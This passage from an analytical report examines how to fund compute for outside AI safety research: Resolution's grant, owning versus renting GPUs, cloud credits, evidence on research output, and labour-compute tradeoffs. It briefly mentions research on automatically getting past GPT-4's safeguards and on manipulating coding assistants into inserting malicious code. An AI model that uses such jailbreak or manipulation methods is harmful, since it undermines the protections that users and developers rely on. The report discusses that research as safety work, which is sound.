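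The base happens to equal Hobbhahn's final stage, but Coefficient committed it to an organisation that was about a month old and had not proved its methods in earlier stages. The published condition for the remaining $52 million concerns staff and compute needs and doesn't mention a measure of safety, although the full agreement may contain other conditions. Coefficient was betting mainly on the people and their plan. It says it wants to make large bets from the start when it has high conviction, and that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

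Resolution wants stronger reasons to expect that a superintelligent AI system would be safe before anyone trains it. Tests can show how a system behaves while people are watching and in control, but Resolution's founders want to know when good behaviour will carry over to situations where people have much less control. They plan to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once, hoping at least one succeeds.

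The founders also see theory as a way to automate research more safely. People can check a proof that an agent produces, then run experiments to test whether the theory matches real models, so a mistaken idea would have to survive both checks. They plan to start with ordinary tools, such as better instructions for coding agents and software that lets one company's model check the work of another's.

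Irving and Jacob Pfau, another founder of Resolution, are co-authors of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues on how automated research could mislead people. In its launch post, Resolution cited the paper and said it was not confident that automation would work in time. It plans to study the ways automation could fail while trying to make it work.

#### How much will go on compute

Resolution plans to buy tokens for agents, and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, but has ruled out large training runs. It hasn't published a compute budget or said how many years the grant will last. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, at salaries well above those in universities and most nonprofits.

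These plans are compatible with very different compute budgets. Suppose the staff grows steadily from 10 to 60 people over two years, and each person costs $500,000 a year including overhead. Staff would then cost about $35 million. If Resolution spent the whole $160 million in those two years, $125 million, or 78% of the grant, would be left for compute and everything else. If it kept 60 people for another two years and spread the grant over all four, staff would cost $95 million, leaving $65 million, or 41%. Hobbhahn's last stage puts 93% into compute, a share that Resolution is unlikely to reach with a staff of this size.

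At $22 an hour, the conditional $52 million alone would pay for about 2.4 million agent-hours. That is enough for each of 60 people to run 20 agents full-time for a year. A researcher might be able to start 20 agents in a morning, but would struggle to read all their output carefully enough to find the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

#### Why one large independent organisation

Resolution's founders expect ideas from one area of research to be useful in others, and think this happens faster when people work together. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will do so only a handful of times. A large organisation can also spread the cost of good security across many projects. AI companies may require such security before they share their best models, and agents built on weaker models would do worse research.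 To keep some of the benefits of small teams, Resolution will give a few research directors wide freedom to choose their projects and staff.

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had asked why an outside group should do this work, since teams inside Anthropic or OpenAI have the best models and plenty of compute. Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company and decided against it. They think the companies' safety teams have concentrated on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They also want to be free to raise the alarm if they find that alignment is harder than the companies hope.

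Resolution's founders acknowledge a shortage of experienced researchers and say their hiring may worsen it. They don't plan to train people who still need substantial supervision, so programmes such as MATS will have to continue doing that. Resolution has also hired staff from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. AISI is unlikely to repeat the project in 2026. It gave no reason, but the departures may have contributed.

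If its methods work, Resolution expects to need at least ten times the $100 million to $150 million it first sought, mostly for tokens. It hopes several donors will provide this once it has shown that partly automated research succeeds, though it hasn't said publicly what result would demonstrate that. Much of the money might come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also links the next wave of safety funding to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Like METR, Resolution may have to decide whether to refuse donations from AI companies' employees, because evidence that alignment is very difficult could reduce the value of the shares that fund its research.

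## Hardware, credits or cash: how the forms compare

A researcher with $10,000 in cash can spend it on GPU time or on something more useful, so a donor needs a reason to give hardware or credits instead. Tyler John met this objection after posting *Just Compute* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post proposed a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy cutting-edge chips and lend them to academics and nonprofits.

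Researchers in AI safety, AI ethics and other fields of social benefit would apply through a simple process, and donors could earmark gifts for a particular field. John thought the nonprofit's cluster would also help by slowing down the leading AI companies, since they couldn't use the chips in it.

One commenter asked why one organisation should buy chips, run a data centre and assess applicants. Applicants might prefer cash, which they could spend on any cloud or on something other than compute. Another reply defended buying chips, arguing that GPU time might be underpriced. If AI systems soon automate valuable research, an hour of GPU time will be worth far more. A charity that owns chips would keep that gain, while the dollar value of cloud credits would stay the same.

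John conceded that running a data centre probably didn't make sense and was "likely way too much overhead". The original reasons for running one were to secure a supply of compute and to take chips from the AI companies. John wasn't worried that academics would rather spend the money on other things, because he thought a specialised charity could administer compute efficiently and would be easy to explain to donors. Someone else objected that donors prefer to fund their favourite research rather than a mixture. The reply was that most major donors lack the time or expertise to vet projects and would rather leave that to others.

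The argument that buying GPUs for safety researchers would slow AI companies is weak at any realistic scale. A B200 costs about $60,000 with networking, so $1 billion would buy about 16,700. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies sign single contracts for the equivalent of 24,000 to 48,000 newer GPUs.

Secure supply is a better argument. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. A researcher with a cash grant could have waited months for a cluster. But a long lease also secures supply, although it protects a charity from rising prices only until it ends. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, but by 17 November Nvidia was reporting renewals of H100-generation chips at up to twice the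 original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

Donors have tried parts of John's idea. Open Philanthropy gave Hofvarpnir Studios $1.44 million over three years to build and maintain a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab, which the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence would also use, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios*. Voltage Park, a company owned by the nonprofit Navigation Fund, bought $500 million of Nvidia chips. Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI* reported that the company would lease them to customers and pass any profit to the fund. Researchers therefore still need money to use the chips.

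### Owning against renting

Suppose a charity buys 64 B200 GPUs, in eight servers, and keeps them for three years. The American resellers Exxact and Colfax list such servers at about $335,000 and $417,000 respectively, and the calculation uses $420,000. Networking and storage add $60,000 per server, based on what SemiAnalysis found for large buyers of H100s.

The charity can rent space in a data centre rather than build one. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* puts the rent at $2,646 a month for a B200 server, plus $850 for the internet connection, on-site help and insurance. The calculation assumes that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, as in an estimate by the cloud company Lyceum, and that cooling adds 14% to the power used. It also assumes that the servers always draw full power, which slightly overstates the bill. It includes one engineer at $200,000 a year, the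 top of the range that MATS advertised for its compute administrator. The resale price is the least certain figure. The calculation uses 30% of the purchase price after three years, because *GPU TCO Analysis*, an anonymous web page, suggests 25% to 35% for H100 servers.

| 64 B200s over three years | Cost |
|---|---|
| Servers | $3,360,000 |
| Networking and storage | $480,000 |
| Hosting | $762,000 |
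| Electricity | $514,000 |
| Internet, on-site help, insurance | $245,000 |
| Engineer | $600,000 |
| Resale | –$1,008,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,953,000** |

The cluster provides 1.68 million GPU-hours, at $2.95 each if it is never idle. Renters pay only for the hours they use, so the comparison depends on how busy the cluster is and on the rental price, which changed a lot in 2026. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found B200s renting for $3.70 to $5.90 an hour in June and July. Lambda's lowest rate in October was $6.69, and EconoTimes's market estimate for late November was $9.52.

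| | 50% use | 90% use | Use at which owning becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | $4.95 million | $4.95 million | – |
| Renting at $4.00 | $3.36 million | $6.05 million | 74% |
| Renting at $6.69 | $5.63 million | $10.13 million | 44% |
| Renting at $9.52 | $8.01 million | $14.41 million | 31% |

At Lambda's October rate, owning is slightly cheaper than renting at 50% use and costs less than half as much at 90%. If the chips are worthless after three years, the use rate above which owning is cheaper rises from 44% to 53%. If rents return to their summer level, owning a half-used cluster would cost almost 50% more than renting. A charity that signs a three-year lease pays for idle time too, so its use rate doesn't affect the comparison. For that charity, buying is cheaper if the lease costs more than $2.95 per GPU-hour.

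Owning fewer servers costs more per hour because the engineer's pay is spread over less hardware. With one server instead of eight, no cluster network and the same engineer, each available hour costs $5.16, and owning costs less than Lambda's rate only above 77% use. A small lab may avoid paying an engineer by asking a doctoral student to look after the machine, but this takes time away from research.

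At today's prices, then, John may have conceded too much. A charity can own chips without running a building, and one engineer accounts for only about a tenth of the spending on 64 GPUs. Keeping the GPUs busy is harder. Epoch AI assumes 71% use in its cost model of a commercial data centre, and a cluster for a few labs could easily fall below that between deadlines. Pooling helps keep GPUs in use. Under Gajewski and Conrad's plan for startups to share a cluster, each startup could use many GPUs for a short burst, and a scheduler would give idle GPUs to whoever could use them.

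*Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) cites a 2018 comparison which similarly found that universities' own machines cost less than the cloud for cluster workloads. American institutions that choose the cloud usually do so for reasons other than saving money.

Universities can make ownership even cheaper for an individual lab. Researchers at the University of Arizona can add servers to the university's cluster and pay only for the hardware (*HPC Buy-In Opportunity*, 2026). Arizona State University's *Rates and Services Pricing Card* listed a machine with four H100s at $154,200 in September 2025. If the university pays for power and staff and the machine lasts five years, the hardware costs $0.88 per available GPU-hour, or $1.76 per GPU-hour used if the GPUs are in use half the time. The estimated market price for renting an H100 was $2.95 an hour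 in late November 2026.

How much the GPUs are used also determines whether they cost less than API queries. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* compared a developer's bill for coding agents on a commercial API with the cost of running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on four B200s. Over about a month, the API cost $8,785. Keeping the GPUs day and night would have cost $10,752, and paying for only 160 hours of a shared machine would have cost $2,560. At November's market price, the two GPU options would cost about $25,600 and $6,100 respectively. An open-weight model cannot replace a commercial model that the researcher wants to study.

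### What credits cost the donor

Credits can cost a donor much less than their face value, because the donor counts them at its list price. Microsoft charges $6.98 an hour for a single H100 in its eastern US region, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026. At that price, $100,000 of credits buys about 14,300 GPU-hours. The cost to Microsoft depends on what it would otherwise have done with the machines:

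- If they would have stood idle, it pays mainly for electricity, around $1,700 at the price and cooling overhead that Epoch AI uses.
- If it would have sold the time as spare capacity, which it can take back at short notice, it loses about $18,500, because it sells such time for $1.29 an hour.
- If it has to turn away a customer at the full price, it loses $100,000.

When researchers let some of their credits expire, all three figures fall. Microsoft may also gain customers from the credits, since researchers who build projects around its services may go on to pay for them.

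A recipient who would otherwise have rented the same GPU-hours at the November market price of $2.95 each saves about $42,000. A company with idle machines can therefore spend $1,700 to give that researcher compute worth $42,000, and announce a gift of $100,000. Both sides benefit, but the researcher gains less than they would from a $100,000 cash grant.

A shortage removes much of the advantage. When every GPU has a paying customer, as in early 2026, the company loses revenue on the hours it gives away, so it has a reason to give fewer just when researchers have the most trouble renting their own. Existing recipients also get less for their credits as prices rise. Between August and October 2026, Amazon raised its price for reserved H100s from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour, so the same credits bought 13% fewer of those hours.

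A charity with its own cluster can also give researchers more compute than they could buy with a cash grant of the same cost. At 90% use, each GPU-hour on the 64 B200s costs $3.27, half what a researcher would pay at Lambda's rate. At 50% use, the cost rises to $5.89, which removes most of the saving. Even at 90% use, the saving benefits only researchers who wanted that much GPU time, and a lab that needed a programmer would be better off with cash worth half as much.

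### The programmes side by side

The table gives each programme's status at the start of December 2026 or, where a date is shown, as last known on that date.

| Programme | Form | Who selects | Typical award | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS cluster | shared cluster | CAIS | share of 80 A100s | closed to new outside users |
| Isambard-AI | time on a public supercomputer | UKRI | 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | open to UK applicants |
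| Stanford HAI, Google credits | cloud credits | Stanford HAI | up to $100,000 | 2026 call closed |
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | API credits | OpenAI | up to $1,000 | open (August) |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | API credits | Anthropic | – | apparently open (September) |
| Thinking Machines, safety grants | fine-tuning credits | Thinking Machines | up to $50,000 | closed, no recipients announced |
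| Schmidt Sciences | cash or its own machines, API credits | staff and outside reviewers | up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | 2026 call closed |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | cash | staff | $50,000–$5 million | closed |
| FAR.AI regranting | cash | FAR.AI, from expert nominations | – | by nomination |
| AISI, Alignment Project | cash, cloud and API credits | AISI staff, reviewers and a board | £50,000–£1 million | closed, repeat unlikely in 2026 |
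| AISI, Challenge Fund | cash, some compute | AISI | £50,000–£200,000 | – |
| AISI, Systemic AI Safety Grants | cash | AISI and UKRI | up to £200,000 | 20 grants awarded |
| AI Safety Fund | cash | Frontier Model Forum | about $450,000 | last call closed in January 2025 |
| Anthropic fellowship | compute with a stipend | Anthropic | about $60,000 of compute | running |
| MATS | compute with a stipend | MATS and its mentors | up to $44,000 of compute | next cohort in January 2027 |
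| Foresight hubs | local compute, office space, cash | staff and advisers | $30,000–$100,000 in cash | call closed in October |

Apart from the fellowships, the only programmes clearly open to general applications are Isambard-AI and the two developers' API credits. A researcher outside the UK who needs GPUs and doesn't want to join a fellowship has very little to apply for.

No form is reliably the fastest, since applicants for OpenAI's credits and for Coefficient's cash could both wait about four months. Existing hardware is quick to share because an administrator only has to create an account. Buying new hardware takes longer, and in early 2026 suppliers were quoting June or July delivery for new B200-generation machines.

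Privacy depends on where an experiment runs, regardless of who pays for it. A developer receives every prompt sent to its API, so it could learn which weakness a researcher is looking for before the paper appears. Buying API access with cash instead of using the developer's credits doesn't change that, although it removes the developer's grant as a source of influence. On a rented GPU, a researcher can run a copy of an open-weight model without its developer seeing the prompts, but the cloud company still controls the machine. Researchers with hazardous data or an embarrassing hypothesis have the most control on hardware that they or their university own.

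The form of support affects who does the administrative work. A shared cluster needs staff, but its users don't have to negotiate prices or repair machines. Cash and cloud credits leave more of this work to the lab. *Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* warns that a university can make its budget look smaller by moving to the cloud and cutting its computing staff, while the work passes to lab members who aren't trained to do it.

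### How each form goes wrong

Free hardware can go unused when researchers can't afford the cloud services that go with it. A commenter on *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, which discussed an earlier plan for a shared safety cluster, gave the example of Google's programme of free time on TPUs, its own AI chips. The programme didn't cover the ordinary cloud services needed to use the chips. According to the commenter, many people left over $50,000 a month of TPU time unused because they couldn't pay cloud bills of under $500 a month. The commenter suggested paying these bills rather than building a cluster that they expected to become obsolete soon. The plan's author agreed that paying the bills should come first, but still thought a shared cluster would be safer in the longer term because Google could end its programme at any time.

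Hardware also ages, and a donor who pays once may not pay to replace it. CAIS, for example, still runs A100s. The University of Chicago's *Purchasing Policies* provide five years of support for equipment that researchers buy, after which the university may recall it. In Epoch AI's model, a large data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computers last three years, and $7 billion if they last seven. An owner can save a lot by keeping old chips, but its users fall further behind researchers with new ones.

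Idle time is easier to fix. The University of Arizona gives researchers all the computing time on the servers they buy and lets others use any time the buyers don't use. A similar scheme at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, *TSCC Condo*, lets participants run large jobs on each other's idle machines.

Credits tie the recipient to one seller. When awarding Google's cloud credits, Stanford HAI prefers proposals that make distinctive use of Google's cloud, including particular Google services. A project designed around those services is harder to move when the credits expire after a year, so the recipient then has to pay Google's prices or spend time rewriting the software.

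University overhead can reduce how much of a cash grant is left for compute. It applies even to some machines on campus. The University of Hawaiʻi, for example, adds indirect costs to the price of leasing a server on its own cluster (*HPC Investment*). Credits avoid overhead if no money passes through the university.

Slow purchasing also reduces how much compute a budget buys when prices are rising. The University of Arizona can no longer lock in hardware prices because the market is too volatile, so it needs a new quote for each purchase. A lab that budgeted $100,000 for B200 time in the summer, at $4.00 an hour, would have expected 25,000 GPU-hours. At the November market price, it would get 10,500.

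Most support leaves little behind when it ends. Users of a shared cluster lose their accounts, and researchers with credits have to start paying or stop. Cash can leave researchers with equipment if the funder allows it, as Schmidt Sciences does. A charity that owns its cluster could keep it running after donations stop by leasing out part of it. The 64 B200s would cost about $707,000 a year to run after the purchase, mostly for hosting, power and the engineer. Leasing out a fifth of the GPU time at Lambda's October rate would cover that, and researchers could use the rest for free.

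## Whether provided compute changes research output

Cheap GPU time helps AI safety only if researchers use it for work they would otherwise have done later, less well or not at all. Providers mostly offer papers as evidence, such as the 109 that CAIS had counted from its cluster by the end of 2024. But a list of supported papers can't show how many depended on the support.

### Supported papers and additional papers

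Programmes choose people who were likely to publish anyway. CAIS says it supports "leading experts", including professors at Berkeley, Stanford and Columbia. Researchers like these can often get compute from another grant, a campus cluster or a co-author with spare GPUs. A paper may also draw on several programmes, as Geodesic's work on Isambard-AI did, and each provider can count the paper as its own success.

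Counterfactual output is research that nobody would have done without the support. Suppose two programmes each spend $2 million and support 100 papers. One gives GPUs to established labs, and the other gives them to groups with no cluster and little money. The table shows what would have happened to the papers without the programmes.

| Without the programme | Established labs | Groups with few alternatives |
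|---|---|---|
| Same paper, using other compute | 75 | 20 |
| Smaller study, same main finding | 15 | 10 |
| No paper | 10 | 70 |
| **Cost per supported paper** | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Cost per additional paper** | $200,000 | about $28,600 |

Both programmes can report 100 papers at $20,000 each, but the second made 70 of its papers possible and the first only 10. These counts leave out improvements to the other papers, which might have been smaller and less convincing without the compute. They also leave out the work researchers would have done without GPUs. If the groups in the second programme would have written 40 other papers on topics that need less compute, the programme raised their total output by only 30.

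User surveys can fail to distinguish projects that would have been abandoned from projects that would have been smaller. In CAIS's survey, 70% of the laboratories that answered said their project would have been impossible "at its current scope". Some may have meant that they would have given up, and others that they would have tested fewer models.

### Ways to measure the difference

Nobody can observe the same group both with and without the compute, so an evaluator needs similar groups that didn't get it.

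Funders could compare recipients with applicants who narrowly missed an award. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute to compare 115 early-career scientists who had won its New Innovator awards with 120 who had scored well but received nothing. AISI could similarly compare the 60 projects it funded from its 2025 shortlist with the 41 it rejected. The result would be rough. If projects produced two papers each on average, with a standard deviation of two, AISI would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 papers per project, and would probably miss a much smaller one. It would also be measuring the combined effect of cash, credits and advice.

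A lottery among qualified applicants makes it fairer to compare winners with losers, because only chance separates them. UKRI already allocates some time on Isambard-AI this way. Applicants to its AI Open Access call review up to five of one another's proposals, and UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers. It serves the top tier first, drawing lots if necessary, and may then draw lots in the middle tier until the compute runs out. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes an earlier call that used the same system to allocate about 2 million GPU-hours in awards of 50,000 to 150,000. That is enough for 13 to 40 projects, so comparing winners and losers within one tier would involve very few projects.

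UKRI introduced the lottery to allocate compute. The trial in UKRI (2025) examines whether applicants make good reviewers and does not measure the effect of the compute. Neither call was for safety research, and the Open Access call had closed by 28 September 2026, according to the British government's *AI open access call*.

Staggering start dates creates a comparison group without turning anyone away. A programme that accepts 60 groups could choose 30 at random to start in January and let the others start in July, then compare the two halves in June. This would suit a provider that can't serve everyone at once. Six months may be long enough to see finished experiments, if not published papers. In the survey reported in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), half of the projects took about four months or less.

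The cheapest method is to ask rejected applicants what they did instead. AISI turned down more than 740 applicants, and could ask each a year later whether they had done the project, how large it was and who paid for the compute. People who had left the field would be less likely to answer, and those hoping for a future grant would have a reason to exaggerate how much the rejection had set back their work. AISI could partly check the answers by searching for the applicants' papers.

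No AI safety programme appears to have published an evaluation that uses any of these methods. The nearest evidence comes from other sciences and from AI research in general.

### Experiments by accident

The most useful study, *Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024), is based on how XSEDE, a US government programme, divided the free supercomputer time it gave scientists until 2022. A committee of about 60 scientists estimated how much compute each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so staff then used a formula to cut the amounts. The size of the cut depended on how busy the machines were, the committee's estimate and the share of the project's funding that came from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Boudou and McKeon controlled for the last two, so the remaining differences in cuts depended mostly on how busy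 the machines were at the time.

Among 711 projects from 2015 to 2022, receiving an extra 10 percentage points of the recommended compute led to about 15% more papers, or about one more for the average project, which produced 6.4. The effect is surprisingly large, since going from 80% to 90% of the recommended amount means only 12.5% more compute. Perhaps this is because some simulations are useless until they are complete. The study leaves out 230 projects for which it found no papers, although projects missing from the sample don't seem to have received a smaller share of what they needed.

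The extra compute also moved researchers towards topics that fewer other XSEDE users worked on, and their most exploratory papers went further from their own earlier research. The papers appeared in equally good journals, and average citations didn't change significantly, but each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations. *Technology commercialization, competition, and the direction of innovation*, a 2026 dissertation with a later version of the study, also links the new directions to fewer citations. A funder that judged its programme by citations might therefore underrate more exploratory research.

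The effect on safety research is probably smaller than XSEDE's in most cases. Many XSEDE users needed machines bigger than any their university owned and couldn't get access to them elsewhere. A safety researcher who is refused a GPU can often rent one or switch to an API. Boudou and McKeon cite a 2011 study by Jacob and Lefgren, which found that NIH grants had only a small effect on publications, apparently because unsuccessful applicants found other funding. A $1,000 credit for a professor with several grants probably has a similarly small effect, but time on a large cluster for a small nonprofit is closer to the XSEDE case.

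*Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) uses the dates when 184 American universities got their first digital computers, between 1950 and 1970. Similar universities often got them years apart. New York University had a UNIVAC I in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission, while the University of Chicago got the same model in 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer.

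Within ten years of a computer's arrival, output in the physical sciences rose about 15% more in subfields that relied heavily on calculation than in those that didn't. Citations per paper rose about 22% more. These percentages are a poor guide to what a safety programme would achieve, because getting a first computer is a much bigger change than going from four GPUs to eight. But compute helped most where researchers already did a lot of calculation by hand, which suggests that free GPUs would do more for interpretability than for mathematical theories of alignment.

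The evidence from an older study is less clear. Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, civil engineering and physics, but not in computer science. They also found an effect in history, where few researchers need a supercomputer, so the universities that owned one may have had other advantages.

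### GPUs and citations in AI research

Studies of AI papers find that those using more GPUs get somewhat more citations. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing and calculated the peak speed of the largest set of GPUs that each paper reported. Ten times as much computing power was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding computing power to their statistical model explained only 0.4 percentage points more of the variation between papers.

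The fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of the total computing power each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Part of this advantage may come from other characteristics of labs that own many GPUs. Percentiles are also a limited guide for funders, because if every group got ten times as many GPUs, they couldn't all rise in percentile.

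Hao and colleagues studied papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Papers accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024 typically used four GPUs. At ICLR, the only one of these conferences that publishes its rejected papers, accepted papers used more compute on average than rejected ones, but the amounts used by the two groups overlapped almost completely. More compute may get a paper more attention without much affecting whether reviewers accept it.

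Both studies depend on what researchers choose to report. Only 38.5% of the language-processing papers gave both the type and number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues also asked authors what they had used, and in 46% of the cases they could check, it was more GPUs than the paper stated. Some of the unreported GPUs had run experiments that the authors left out. A provider with its own cluster has much better data, because software such as Slurm can log every job, including those that fail.

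### What universities stopped doing

Compute can change which research people attempt even when the number of papers stays the same. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Academic labs built about 65% of the models that used the most compute for their time in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

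University researchers moved to topics that needed less compute, or studied models that companies had released. For example, after Google published its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about BERT and related models at the NeurIPS conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities had increased their participation in AI conferences since 2012. It attributed the widening gap between the firms and less prestigious universities to compute.

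Later figures show that academics kept working on large models. In the papers that Hao and colleagues collected, 4,851 senior authors worked at universities and 1,425 in industry. But only 13% of the papers dealt with the initial training of a model, while nearly half were about using a finished one. This pattern suits much of safety research, which often tests or alters existing models, but it leaves a gap in studies of how dangerous behaviour first develops during training. Geodesic could do this kind of work because it had Isambard-AI.

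### The National AI Research Resource

The largest current programme of this kind in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in 2024 with other federal agencies and private companies. It provides computing, data, models and training. By early 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. That is about twice what Isambard-AI can provide in a year. These figures show that free compute is popular, but people also request it when they could have paid for compute themselves.

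NSF says many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without NAIRR, and gives examples. A group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output still looked normal. A Cornell group built a simulated world in which AI systems try to untie knots. NSF doesn't compare these teams with applicants who got nothing. The OECD nevertheless calls NAIRR "a proven national research infrastructure", and NSF has invited proposals for a permanent operations centre.

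NAIRR also supported Aldighieri and Malpassi's study of how early computers affected science. The study's acknowledgments list two other funders, and a reader can't tell how much the provided compute contributed.

NAIRR has hundreds of projects, so it could measure its effect much better than any safety programme could. If NSF followed up the teams it turned down, it could break down the results by field and type of university. Safety funders could then use the figures for machine learning as a rough guide.

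### Effects that paper counts miss

Provided compute can let researchers study larger models, a benefit that a count of papers may not show. NAIRR supports the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which is meant to let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models. A researcher who moves from a small model to a large one may still publish one paper a year, but the findings are more likely to apply to the systems people use.

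Researchers with more GPUs can also finish a replication sooner. When a company reports a worrying result, an outside check is more useful if it is finished before the company releases its next model. Many replications never become papers.

Compute might also persuade some researchers to stay at universities, where they are freer to publish. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that AI researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. But the highest-paid 1% of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. An equal share of the CAIS cluster, worth about $13,000 a year, won't keep anyone with such an offer. It may matter more to a new professor who likes university life but can't run the experiments they want.

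### Unwanted effects

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers and warned that free compute can worsen inequality if it goes to people who already have plenty. In the worked example, the same money produced ten extra papers from the established labs and 70 from the other groups. Programmes that select applicants by their publications will tend to choose the established labs.

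Researchers may also use the compute to make AI more capable. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted governments to pair any increase in academic compute with a focus on reducing risk, and suggested work on interpretability, safety and security. General programmes may instead aim to advance capabilities. UKRI's earlier Isambard-AI call asked for projects that would "expand AI capabilities", so more output from that call could add to the problems that safety researchers are trying to solve.

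Even if an evaluator established that a paper labelled as safety research depended on provided compute, they would still have to decide whether it made AI safer. Andy Zou and colleagues used the CAIS cluster to develop an automatic way of getting past the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Their paper exposed a weakness that developers needed to know about, but it also gave attackers a method. WebArena, the set of realistic websites on the CAIS list, can help researchers find out what AI agents might do wrong, and it can also help companies build more capable agents. Safety researchers would probably disagree about whether each paper made AI safer.

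## Whether compute is the binding constraint on outside safety research

Compute is a group's binding constraint only if spending a little more on it would add more research than spending the same money on anything else. Extra compute can lead to more research, as it did for the scientists who used XSEDE, and still be a poor use of money if the donor could have added more by paying for another researcher or for someone to supervise a lab's existing researchers. Whether compute is the binding constraint can differ between two labs in the same building, and can change within a year.

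### What else $100,000 buys

One way to test whether compute is the binding constraint is to ask what use of an extra $100,000 would add most to a group's work over the next year. Spent on compute, that sum would rent eight H100s for four months at Lambda's October rate, or pay for about 4,500 agent-hours at $22 an hour, the cost in Anthropic's first study of automated research.

Epoch AI estimates that AI postdocs earn around $50,000 a year and the best-paid company researchers over $30 million. The same $100,000 would cover two years of a postdoc's pay before overhead, or about seven working hours of one of those company researchers. It could also pay for mentoring. If an experienced researcher costs $500,000 a year with overhead, $100,000 pays for one day a week for a year, enough to meet eight junior researchers for an hour each week.

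Companies don't sell the kind of model access that METR has at Anthropic, so $100,000 may make no difference to a group that needs it.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula from economics to describe how labour and compute combine in AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is compute and L is labour. The weight α sets how much compute matters to the work, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the output of a group that keeps adding researchers to a fixed amount of compute approaches a ceiling, because the researchers end up waiting for experiments.

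With α = 0.2 and ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 / (0.2/K + 0.8/L). For a safety group that spends $400,000 a year on staff, the table shows how much an extra $100,000 would add to output, depending on what the group already spends on compute.

| Compute budget | $100,000 more for compute | $100,000 more for staff |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | +80% | +7% |
| $200,000 | +13% | +15% |
| $400,000 | +4% | +19% |

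A group that spends $400,000 on staff should buy more compute if it has only $50,000 of it, but hire if it has $400,000. The better choice changes at around $200,000 of compute, half the staff budget. Hiring more people raises that threshold. If the group with $200,000 of compute doubled its staff budget to $800,000, another $100,000 would add 20% if spent on compute and only 6% if spent on people.

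The result also depends on how easily researchers can replace compute with careful thought. If ρ is close to zero, they can replace a lot of it, and the group with $50,000 of compute would gain 25% from more compute and 20% from more staff, which greatly weakens the case for free GPUs. Forethought reports estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy between −1.2 and −0.15, but thinks AI research most likely falls between −0.2 and 0, partly because researchers can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early.

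The numbers in this example are invented, and Forethought calls its note rough. The formula still explains why people disagree about the bottleneck even though each is right about their own lab.

### How much the companies' researchers use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives one measure of how much researchers use when compute is plentiful. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at API list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top users at up to $23,000 a day. At the median rate, a $50,000 grant would last about 21 days, and OpenAI's $1,000 award for outside researchers would last less than half a day.

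The table spreads the support that outside researchers get over working days.

| Recipient | Compute per working day |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, median researcher (agents only) | $2,400 |
| Geodesic, whole organisation, from AISI | about $2,000 |
| MATS technical fellow, winter 2027 | up to $760 |
| Anthropic fellow | about $710 |
| Thinking Machines safety grant, whole project | up to $400 |
| MATS fellow, early 2026 | $200 |
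| CAIS user with an equal share | about $50 |
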